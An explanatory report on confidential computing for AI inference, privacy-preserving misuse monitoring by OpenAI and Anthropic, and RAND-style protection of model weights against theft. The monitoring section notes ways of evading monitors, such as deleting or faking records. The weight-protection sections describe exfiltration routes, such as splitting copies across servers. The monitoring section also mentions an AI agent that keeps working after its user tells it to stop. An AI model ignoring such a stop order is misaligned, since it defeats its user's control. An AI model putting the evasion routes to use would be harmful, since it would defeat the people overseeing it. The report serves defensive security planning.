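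On September 16, 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault, which gives each customer a dedicated deployment of Cohere's models. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the feature combines a protected virtual machine on Intel or AMD processors with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, at no extra charge. Manoj Govindassamy, who directs inference serving at Cohere, said that neither Cohere, the cloud provider nor the cluster operator can see customers' data.

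Every reply comes with an attestation report. Cohere registers the expected values for its hardware and software with Intel's verification service, which can compare them with each virtual machine's measurements when the machine starts. Kerner found it unclear whether this check also takes place on each request. Cohere also plans to publish the whole serving program so that auditors can check whether it logs or leaks data.

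Cohere's weights are also protected in principle, because the cloud provider cannot read the memory of the machines it hosts them on. Neither Kerner nor Govindassamy mentions this or says whether Cohere's own staff could open a shell inside the virtual machine, as Phala's operators could with its developer images.

### How the five services compare

| Service | Staff whom it excludes | Shells on host and guest | Accelerator | What outsiders can verify | Claim about weights |
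|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mantle (AWS) | AWS's, the model maker's and the customer's | None on either | Unnamed in AWS's post | Nothing directly | Attestation covers the services that handle weights; no promise to their owners |
| PCC at Google (Apple) | Apple's and Google's | None on either, once the protections are complete | NVIDIA GPUs | Devices check the software; Apple has promised binaries and live test nodes | None |
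| Private AI Compute (Google) | Google's | Administrative commands remain, under strict rules | Google TPUs | Published fingerprints, which outsiders could not fully check in 2025 | None for this service |
| Private Inference (OpenAI) | OpenAI's | Unknown | Unknown | Attestation, for customers in the test | None in launch reports |
| Model Vault (Cohere) | Cohere's and the cloud provider's | Unknown for the guest | NVIDIA GPUs | An attestation report with each reply; published code to follow | None in launch reports |

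Mantle and PCC, the two services with the clearest statements about shell access, differ most in what outsiders can check. An Apple customer's device can check a PCC server and refuse to use it, while a Bedrock customer has only AWS's description of Mantle. This difference matters less to the owner of the weights than to the public, because the owner could negotiate private evidence from AWS. Anthropic, for example, may have seen more about Mantle than AWS has published.

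Where the table has gaps, a buyer should ask what happens when a server fails at night and who can sign a new image.

### Watching for abuse without reading prompts

Companies that serve powerful models also look for customers who misuse them, and people normally review the suspicious cases. If nobody can look into the server, the companies need another way to check for misuse.

The conflict with privacy became public in 2026, when Anthropic began requiring business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Kerner cites reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton then restricted their use of Anthropic's models.

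OpenAI offers some customers zero data retention, which means it keeps none of their prompts or replies after processing a request. Its automated checks for these customers used to judge each interaction separately. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes how such checks can miss a planned cyberattack when each request looks like ordinary research and only the full set is suspicious. Other warning signs also appear only over time, such as an AI agent that keeps working after its user has told it to stop.

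Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI previewed in August 2026, looks at related interactions together. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains the arrangement, which works roughly like this:

1. The customer's prompts and replies stay on machines that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.
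2. An automated system reads related interactions and looks for patterns of misuse.
3. It discards the content after the analysis and keeps only a narrow signal about any abuse, as OpenAI adds in OpenAI's *pacing our model development*.
4. OpenAI's staff see the category and severity of the alert. The customer receives the full alert.
5. OpenAI decides whether to act. A customer who disagrees can choose to send the relevant content as part of an appeal.

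The fourth step gives staff less to go on than they would have with the conversation in front of them, and that matters because real abuse is rare. Suppose OpenAI has 10,000 business customers, of whom 10 are planning attacks, and the system flags 9 of the 10 along with 1% of the honest customers. It then raises about 109 alerts:

share of alerts that are correct = 9 ÷ (9 + 100) ≈ 8%

These numbers are invented, but any monitor that looks for something rare has this problem. Reviewers who can read the conversations might clear most honest customers in minutes. If nobody can read them, OpenAI has to ask each customer for evidence, restrict some who have done nothing wrong, or ignore milder alerts. An attacker has no reason to share incriminating prompts and might invent innocent ones.

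In the first step, if the records are on the customer's own machines, a customer planning an attack may try to alter or delete them before the system reads them. OpenAI did not explain in August how it would detect this. The design is probably more reliable against a criminal who has stolen an honest company's account, because that company wants the alert and will cooperate.

Customer-held keys protect the records only in storage, because the automated system has to read the decrypted records. To exclude its staff fully, OpenAI would have to restrict access to the analysis machines as tightly as to the machines that run the model. OpenAI's August post does not describe the analysis machines, but Miller links to a later white paper on the system.

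Staff can still see one category of content, images that OpenAI's systems flag as apparent child sexual abuse material. US law requires OpenAI to report this material, so it keeps the flagged images for manual review, even for customers with zero retention. The server therefore needs a route that can send out a whole image. Whoever writes the flagging rule controls what leaves by that route, and a malicious or careless change to the rule could let more out. The arrangement also does not cover the consumer versions of ChatGPT.

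Anthropic followed in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to 凤凰网, the data stays in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys, and the monitoring system sends alerts directly to the customer without Anthropic's staff looking at the data. Anthropic planned to make the service fully available in the autumn. It doesn't charge for the service, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage and traffic. Both leading developers have concluded that they can monitor at least some business customers without routinely reading their conversations.

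In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates may be the most persistent. Abusers change their methods, so the company has to revise its monitoring software often, and every revision is new code with permission to read customers' prompts. The company then has to choose between speed and careful review, as it does with urgent security patches.

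## What protecting model weights would require

Most of the services described so far promise customers that the provider's staff cannot read their prompts. A company can use much of the same technology to protect its weights. As *private ai clouds are the future of inference* points out, if a server decrypts the weights only inside its protected area, a thief has to break the same protections that guard the prompts.

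A user's device can refuse to send their prompt to a server that fails a check. Weights belong to the company that runs the model, which checks servers through its own key service, and the people who manage that service are among those it needs to keep away from the weights. The company also can't delete the weights after use, because it needs a master copy and its researchers have to study and retrain the model. However, it doesn't have to convince the public, so it can keep its server software secret and show the evidence only to reviewers it chooses.

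### RAND's five security levels

In the 2024 study that listed 38 ways of stealing weights, RAND also described five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the one before. RAND offers them as rough benchmarks for planning.

| Level | Attackers it should mostly stop | Access to weights | Confidential computing | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Relevant staff only, with a log | Not required | Not covered |
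| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights stay on servers; staff use hardware security keys | Not required | Not covered, though among the biggest remaining risks |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | No direct read access, even for authorized staff | Not required | Screening, monitoring and approval by several people |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Only through specialized hardware with a simple interface | Required where available | Stricter screening, occasional integrity tests |
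| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | An isolated network, or a tamperproof device that cannot output the weights | Required | Supervised access for everyone |

SL3 rules out direct read access because anyone who can read the file can copy it. RAND suggests three ways for staff to work without it:

- They use a program that the security team has judged hard to abuse. For inference, it could accept text and return only the model's answer.
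- They run any code they like on a server that limits how much data can leave.
- They work freely on an isolated network, in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave.

The first option needs careful design, because a thief can steal all the weights by repeatedly calling a function that returns one at a time. An inference server with no operator login and no such function can meet this part of SL3. SL3 also requires machines that the company shares with no other organization, regular searches of the premises for unauthorized devices, and two independent layers of defense, each of which must hold even if the other fails completely.

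At SL4, RAND asks for confidential computing that resists physical attacks, and noted in 2024 that GPUs did not offer this. Chip makers still exclude the more sophisticated physical attacks from what they protect against, so a company can't simply buy that protection. RAND also suspects that a standard cloud service cannot isolate weights well enough, and says the company's hardware needs at least a separate room. Ordinary rented servers would therefore probably fall short of SL4 even if nobody could log in to them. RAND suggests Bottlerocket, configured for maximum security, as one of the operating systems for SL4. The configuration matters because an administrator can reopen a privileged session on Bottlerocket's standard versions.

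The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about the top two security levels. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024. Apple and Cohere have since used it in commercial services.

AI companies do not publish their security levels. The talk *Security* estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4.

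### The highest level has no public API

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted requirements for SL5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, starting with those that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, though not all contributors necessarily endorse it.

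The SL5 network has no connection to the outside world and no publicly accessible parts, so a company could not serve the public from it. The draft is mainly meant for a company close to automating its own AI research, whose best model would earn more from internal work than from customers. To also sell access to that model, the company would have to accept weaker protection for the public copies. RAND made a similar point in 2024, when it called for research into devices that could serve a model at SL5 without being able to output its weights.

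Within the network, every system that handles the weights is in a smaller "weight enclave". Thiergart and colleagues prohibit interactive coding there, and all code must pass testing and be signed before it runs. This applies the no-shell rule to researchers as well as operators. Experiments that don't need the weights run elsewhere on the network, under looser rules.

Signing each program is not enough, because an attacker who controls the server might combine several approved operations to copy out the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the accelerator's firmware check the order of operations, or that companies allow only larger operations they have verified as a whole. They also want accelerators that can refuse access to the server they are plugged into. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, this isolation depends on the main processor's confidential mode, which *TEE.fail* attacked.

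*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that companies cannot reach SL5 without government help, since only governments can provide the necessary counterintelligence. It also argues that companies have too little incentive to pay for SL5, because much of the benefit goes to the rest of society. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private background checks would be enough.

### What Anthropic discloses

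Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's own category, and its security measures are meant to protect weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies. The company described some of its more than 100 new controls and said that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles. Two of the controls it described directly affect operators.

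The first is two-party control. An employee who needs access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. The second is a limit on outbound bandwidth, the speed at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic called its limits preliminary, but expected eventually to lower them until a thief would struggle to finish copying a model before someone noticed.

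Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists ten notable controls. For example, holders of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and sensitive systems reject valid credentials used from an unapproved network. None of the ten removes interactive access from the servers that run Claude. Like Google, Anthropic mostly restricts access, while AWS says it has removed logins from the servers that run Claude on Bedrock.

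Anthropic's ASL-3 is not meant to stop three groups: state programs that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with comparable resources, and "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. ASL-3 therefore leaves out the employees best placed to steal a model, and in this respect it is weaker than RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop insiders. The Google and OpenAI disclosures described earlier can't be compared in the same way because they mostly concern production services in general or customers' data.

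### How long a copy takes

A bandwidth limit works because weights are large and replies are small:

copying time = bytes to copy × 8 ÷ bits per second

The one-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example takes up 1 TB at one byte per parameter. A thief might need much less. RAND points out that models still work reasonably well at four bits per weight and that part of some models may be dangerous on its own. It advises companies to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size.

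| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 TB | Time to copy 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days |
| SL3 example, 400 KB an hour | 285 years | 29 years |
| SL4, 5% of the weights' size a year | 20 years | 2 years |
| SL5, 50 GB a month | 20 months | 2 months |

For a model of this size, the SL5 limit is looser than the SL4 limit, but it applies to an isolated network where several people must approve every transfer.

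If outbound traffic were limited to 1 megabit per second, an intruder who went unnoticed for three days could copy about 32 GB, or 3% of a 1 TB model. Without the limit, the same intruder could copy the whole model in minutes. But the SolarWinds attackers went unnoticed for months, long enough to copy 1 TB even at the limited speed.

The limit also has to cover the whole fleet. Suppose 1,000 servers each hold a full copy of a 1 TB model and can each send 1 megabit per second. A thief who controls all of them can take a different piece from each and assemble the model in a little over two hours. RAND's suggested quota for researchers has the same problem. One researcher allowed 1 GB a month would need 83 years to copy 1 TB, but someone who controlled all 50 accounts RAND suggests would need 20 months, or two months if the model were 100 GB.

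The experts disagreed about such limits because a public service has to send out replies. Some considered the limits very useful and easy to accommodate, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. A server that produces 1,000 tokens a second at about four bytes each sends out 126 GB a year. That is more than double the SL4 limit for a 1 TB model, and RAND applies the limit to everything leaving a protected site, which may be a whole data center. The company could compress replies or, as Thiergart and colleagues propose for their isolated network, remove the model's hidden reasoning before sending them. A large public service would probably still need a looser limit than SL4's, backed by monitoring.

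A limit on outgoing data that is enforced by the inference program would do little against an attacker who had taken over that program, as one did at NEAR AI. RAND therefore wants hardware to enforce the limit, for example with cables of limited capacity. A hardware limit would still slow the theft of weights after every software defense had failed, so it suits a server without a shell, whose main weakness is a bug in approved software.

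### Keys that open only on approved machines

Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic proposed in a paper that a key service release the key to the weights only to a server that passes attestation. Irregular says the design protects both the weights and users' data. According to Red Hat, the paper calls for mutual attestation. The model's owner needs proof about the server before releasing the key, and the customer needs proof before sending data.

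The *Weight Custody Manifest* applies key release to weights that leave the owner's servers, for example when a bank insists on running a model on its own machines. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released it in September as a developer preview. NVIDIA has published a reference design with the same aim.

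The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, describes an exchange much like AWS's key release, in which the key service encrypts the weights' key to a server that presents the right evidence. The model's builder and the custodian, the party that runs the key service, both sign a manifest, a file that identifies the weights and lists the approved software measurements and the required hardware evidence. The manifest can also require evidence from the GPU, and the key service checks that nobody has withdrawn approval. The server must then renew its permission regularly or stop serving and erase the key.

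Renewal lets the owner withdraw access from a server that is already running, which AWS's example policy does not. This works only if the approved software erases the key, and the Agentic AI Foundation warns that the sample code cannot by itself guarantee that.

In the public demonstration, the key service released a key for the approved measurement and refused one for a changed measurement. But the demonstration used synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, ran as an ordinary program, and loaded no weights. The 91 public tests also use synthetic certificates and do not check the GPU's signatures. They show that the decision logic works as written. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds, according to Pogorelec.

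The manifest cannot detect an attacker who signs with a key extracted from a genuine chip, as in the WireTap and TEE.fail experiments. Like any attestation scheme, it also accepts approved software that has a function for exporting the weights.

### Whether the cloud's staff are insiders

Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude through their clouds, so their staff work near the weights. A critic argued in an online debate that this arrangement broke Anthropic's own policy. In its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic promises protection against corporate espionage teams, with no exception for teams at cloud companies. The critic argued that a senior executive at one of these companies could send such a team to a data center and have the access records altered, and that a competent team with unlimited access to a running server could extract the weights.

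An Anthropic employee first replied that the policy excluded this case, because insiders with access to systems that process weights were out of scope. The critic objected that most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. Counting cloud staff would enlarge the excluded group from perhaps 50–100 people to 2,000–3,000. The employee then gave a narrower reading, in which only people authorized to access weights counted as sophisticated insiders. On that reading, the policy covers cloud staff who can reach the machines but are not authorized to access the weights. The employee believed that Anthropic was well protected against these staff, but did not know every detail of how it had checked its partners. A member of Anthropic's security team said that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud but could not discuss particular partners.

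Others found the scenario implausible because executives would risk prison and their company's reputation. The critic also thought it unlikely, estimating about a 6% chance that one of the three companies would attempt such a theft within a year. One participant cited Nitro and NCC Group's review as evidence that physical access to a building does not give access to data.

That reply is fairly convincing if the attacker is a single dishonest AWS employee, who has no login and can't easily replace the host's software. It is weaker against the critic's scenario, because AWS writes and signs that software and could change it. NCC Group did not examine physical security, and Nitro protects only the copies of the weights at AWS. A model company that worries about its cloud provider as a whole needs protection that the provider doesn't control, such as attestation and memory encryption from a separate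 chip maker, and those have their own physical weaknesses.

Anthropic requires partners that host its models to apply equivalent controls, including insider-threat protections and access approval, but it has not published evidence that they do. The February 2026 report kept the disputed definition of sophisticated insiders, so readers still can't tell from it which cloud staff the policy covers.

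### Four groups against a fleet without shells

Suppose a company removes every login from its inference fleet, on both hosts and guests, and ties the key to approved images. The fleet would deal with the four groups described at the start as follows:

| Group | What it can no longer do | What it could still try |
|---|---|---|
| The model company's staff | Open a session and read the weights from memory | Get a malicious image approved, change the key policy, or use a copy outside the fleet |
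| The cloud provider's staff | Log in to the host and dump a guest's memory | Change the host's software, or misuse the control plane |
| Data-center technicians | Use a keyboard or console to get a shell | Attach equipment to the memory, or take parts away |
| Outsiders with a stolen account | Turn the account into a shell | Misuse the administrative API, approve a bad release, or exploit a bug in the inference program |

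Blocking operator logins helps most against the company's own staff and thieves who have taken over their accounts, since they would otherwise have the easiest access. It helps least against technicians, who gain little from a login.

### Copies and routes outside the fleet

RAND warns that a thief can still take the weights if a less secure copy exists anywhere, however well the company protects the other copies. The inference fleet is one of five settings RAND considers, along with training, research, internal use and installation at another organization.

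Research access is the hardest of these to close. Researchers who study a model's internal workings or debug a training run often use tools that give them full access to the weights. RAND notes that popular versions of these tools satisfy none of its three SL3 options. For some retraining, it suggests a narrower interface that passes data forward through the model and sends corrections back without showing the weights. Researchers who need more freedom would have to use an output-limited server or an isolated room. If a company locks down inference but still lets researchers log in to its research cluster, a dishonest researcher can copy the model from there.

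Stored copies need a similar rule. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each intentional copy, and that at most 20 people be able to make one. Anthropic also uses cloud policies that stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. The rule must also cover backups and old versions, and the company has to protect the encryption keys as carefully as the files.

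An attacker could also still reach the weights through the release pipeline. The pipeline's protection depends on how many independent people must approve an image or a change to the key policy.

Finally, an outsider can imitate a model without breaking into a server, by training another model on its answers, which is known as distillation. This does not reproduce the weights, but it can transfer some of the model's abilities. RAND recommends limiting how fast each account can use the model, and gives 100 tokens a second as an example. At that rate, one account would need 116 days to collect a billion tokens, but 100 accounts would need little more than a day. The company therefore has to look for suspicious patterns across accounts, which is harder if it has promised not to read customers' prompts.

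A rival could also use stolen research to train a comparable model. A later RAND report extends the five levels to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI models. Companies can keep weights in a few controlled places, but this knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and the people who developed it.
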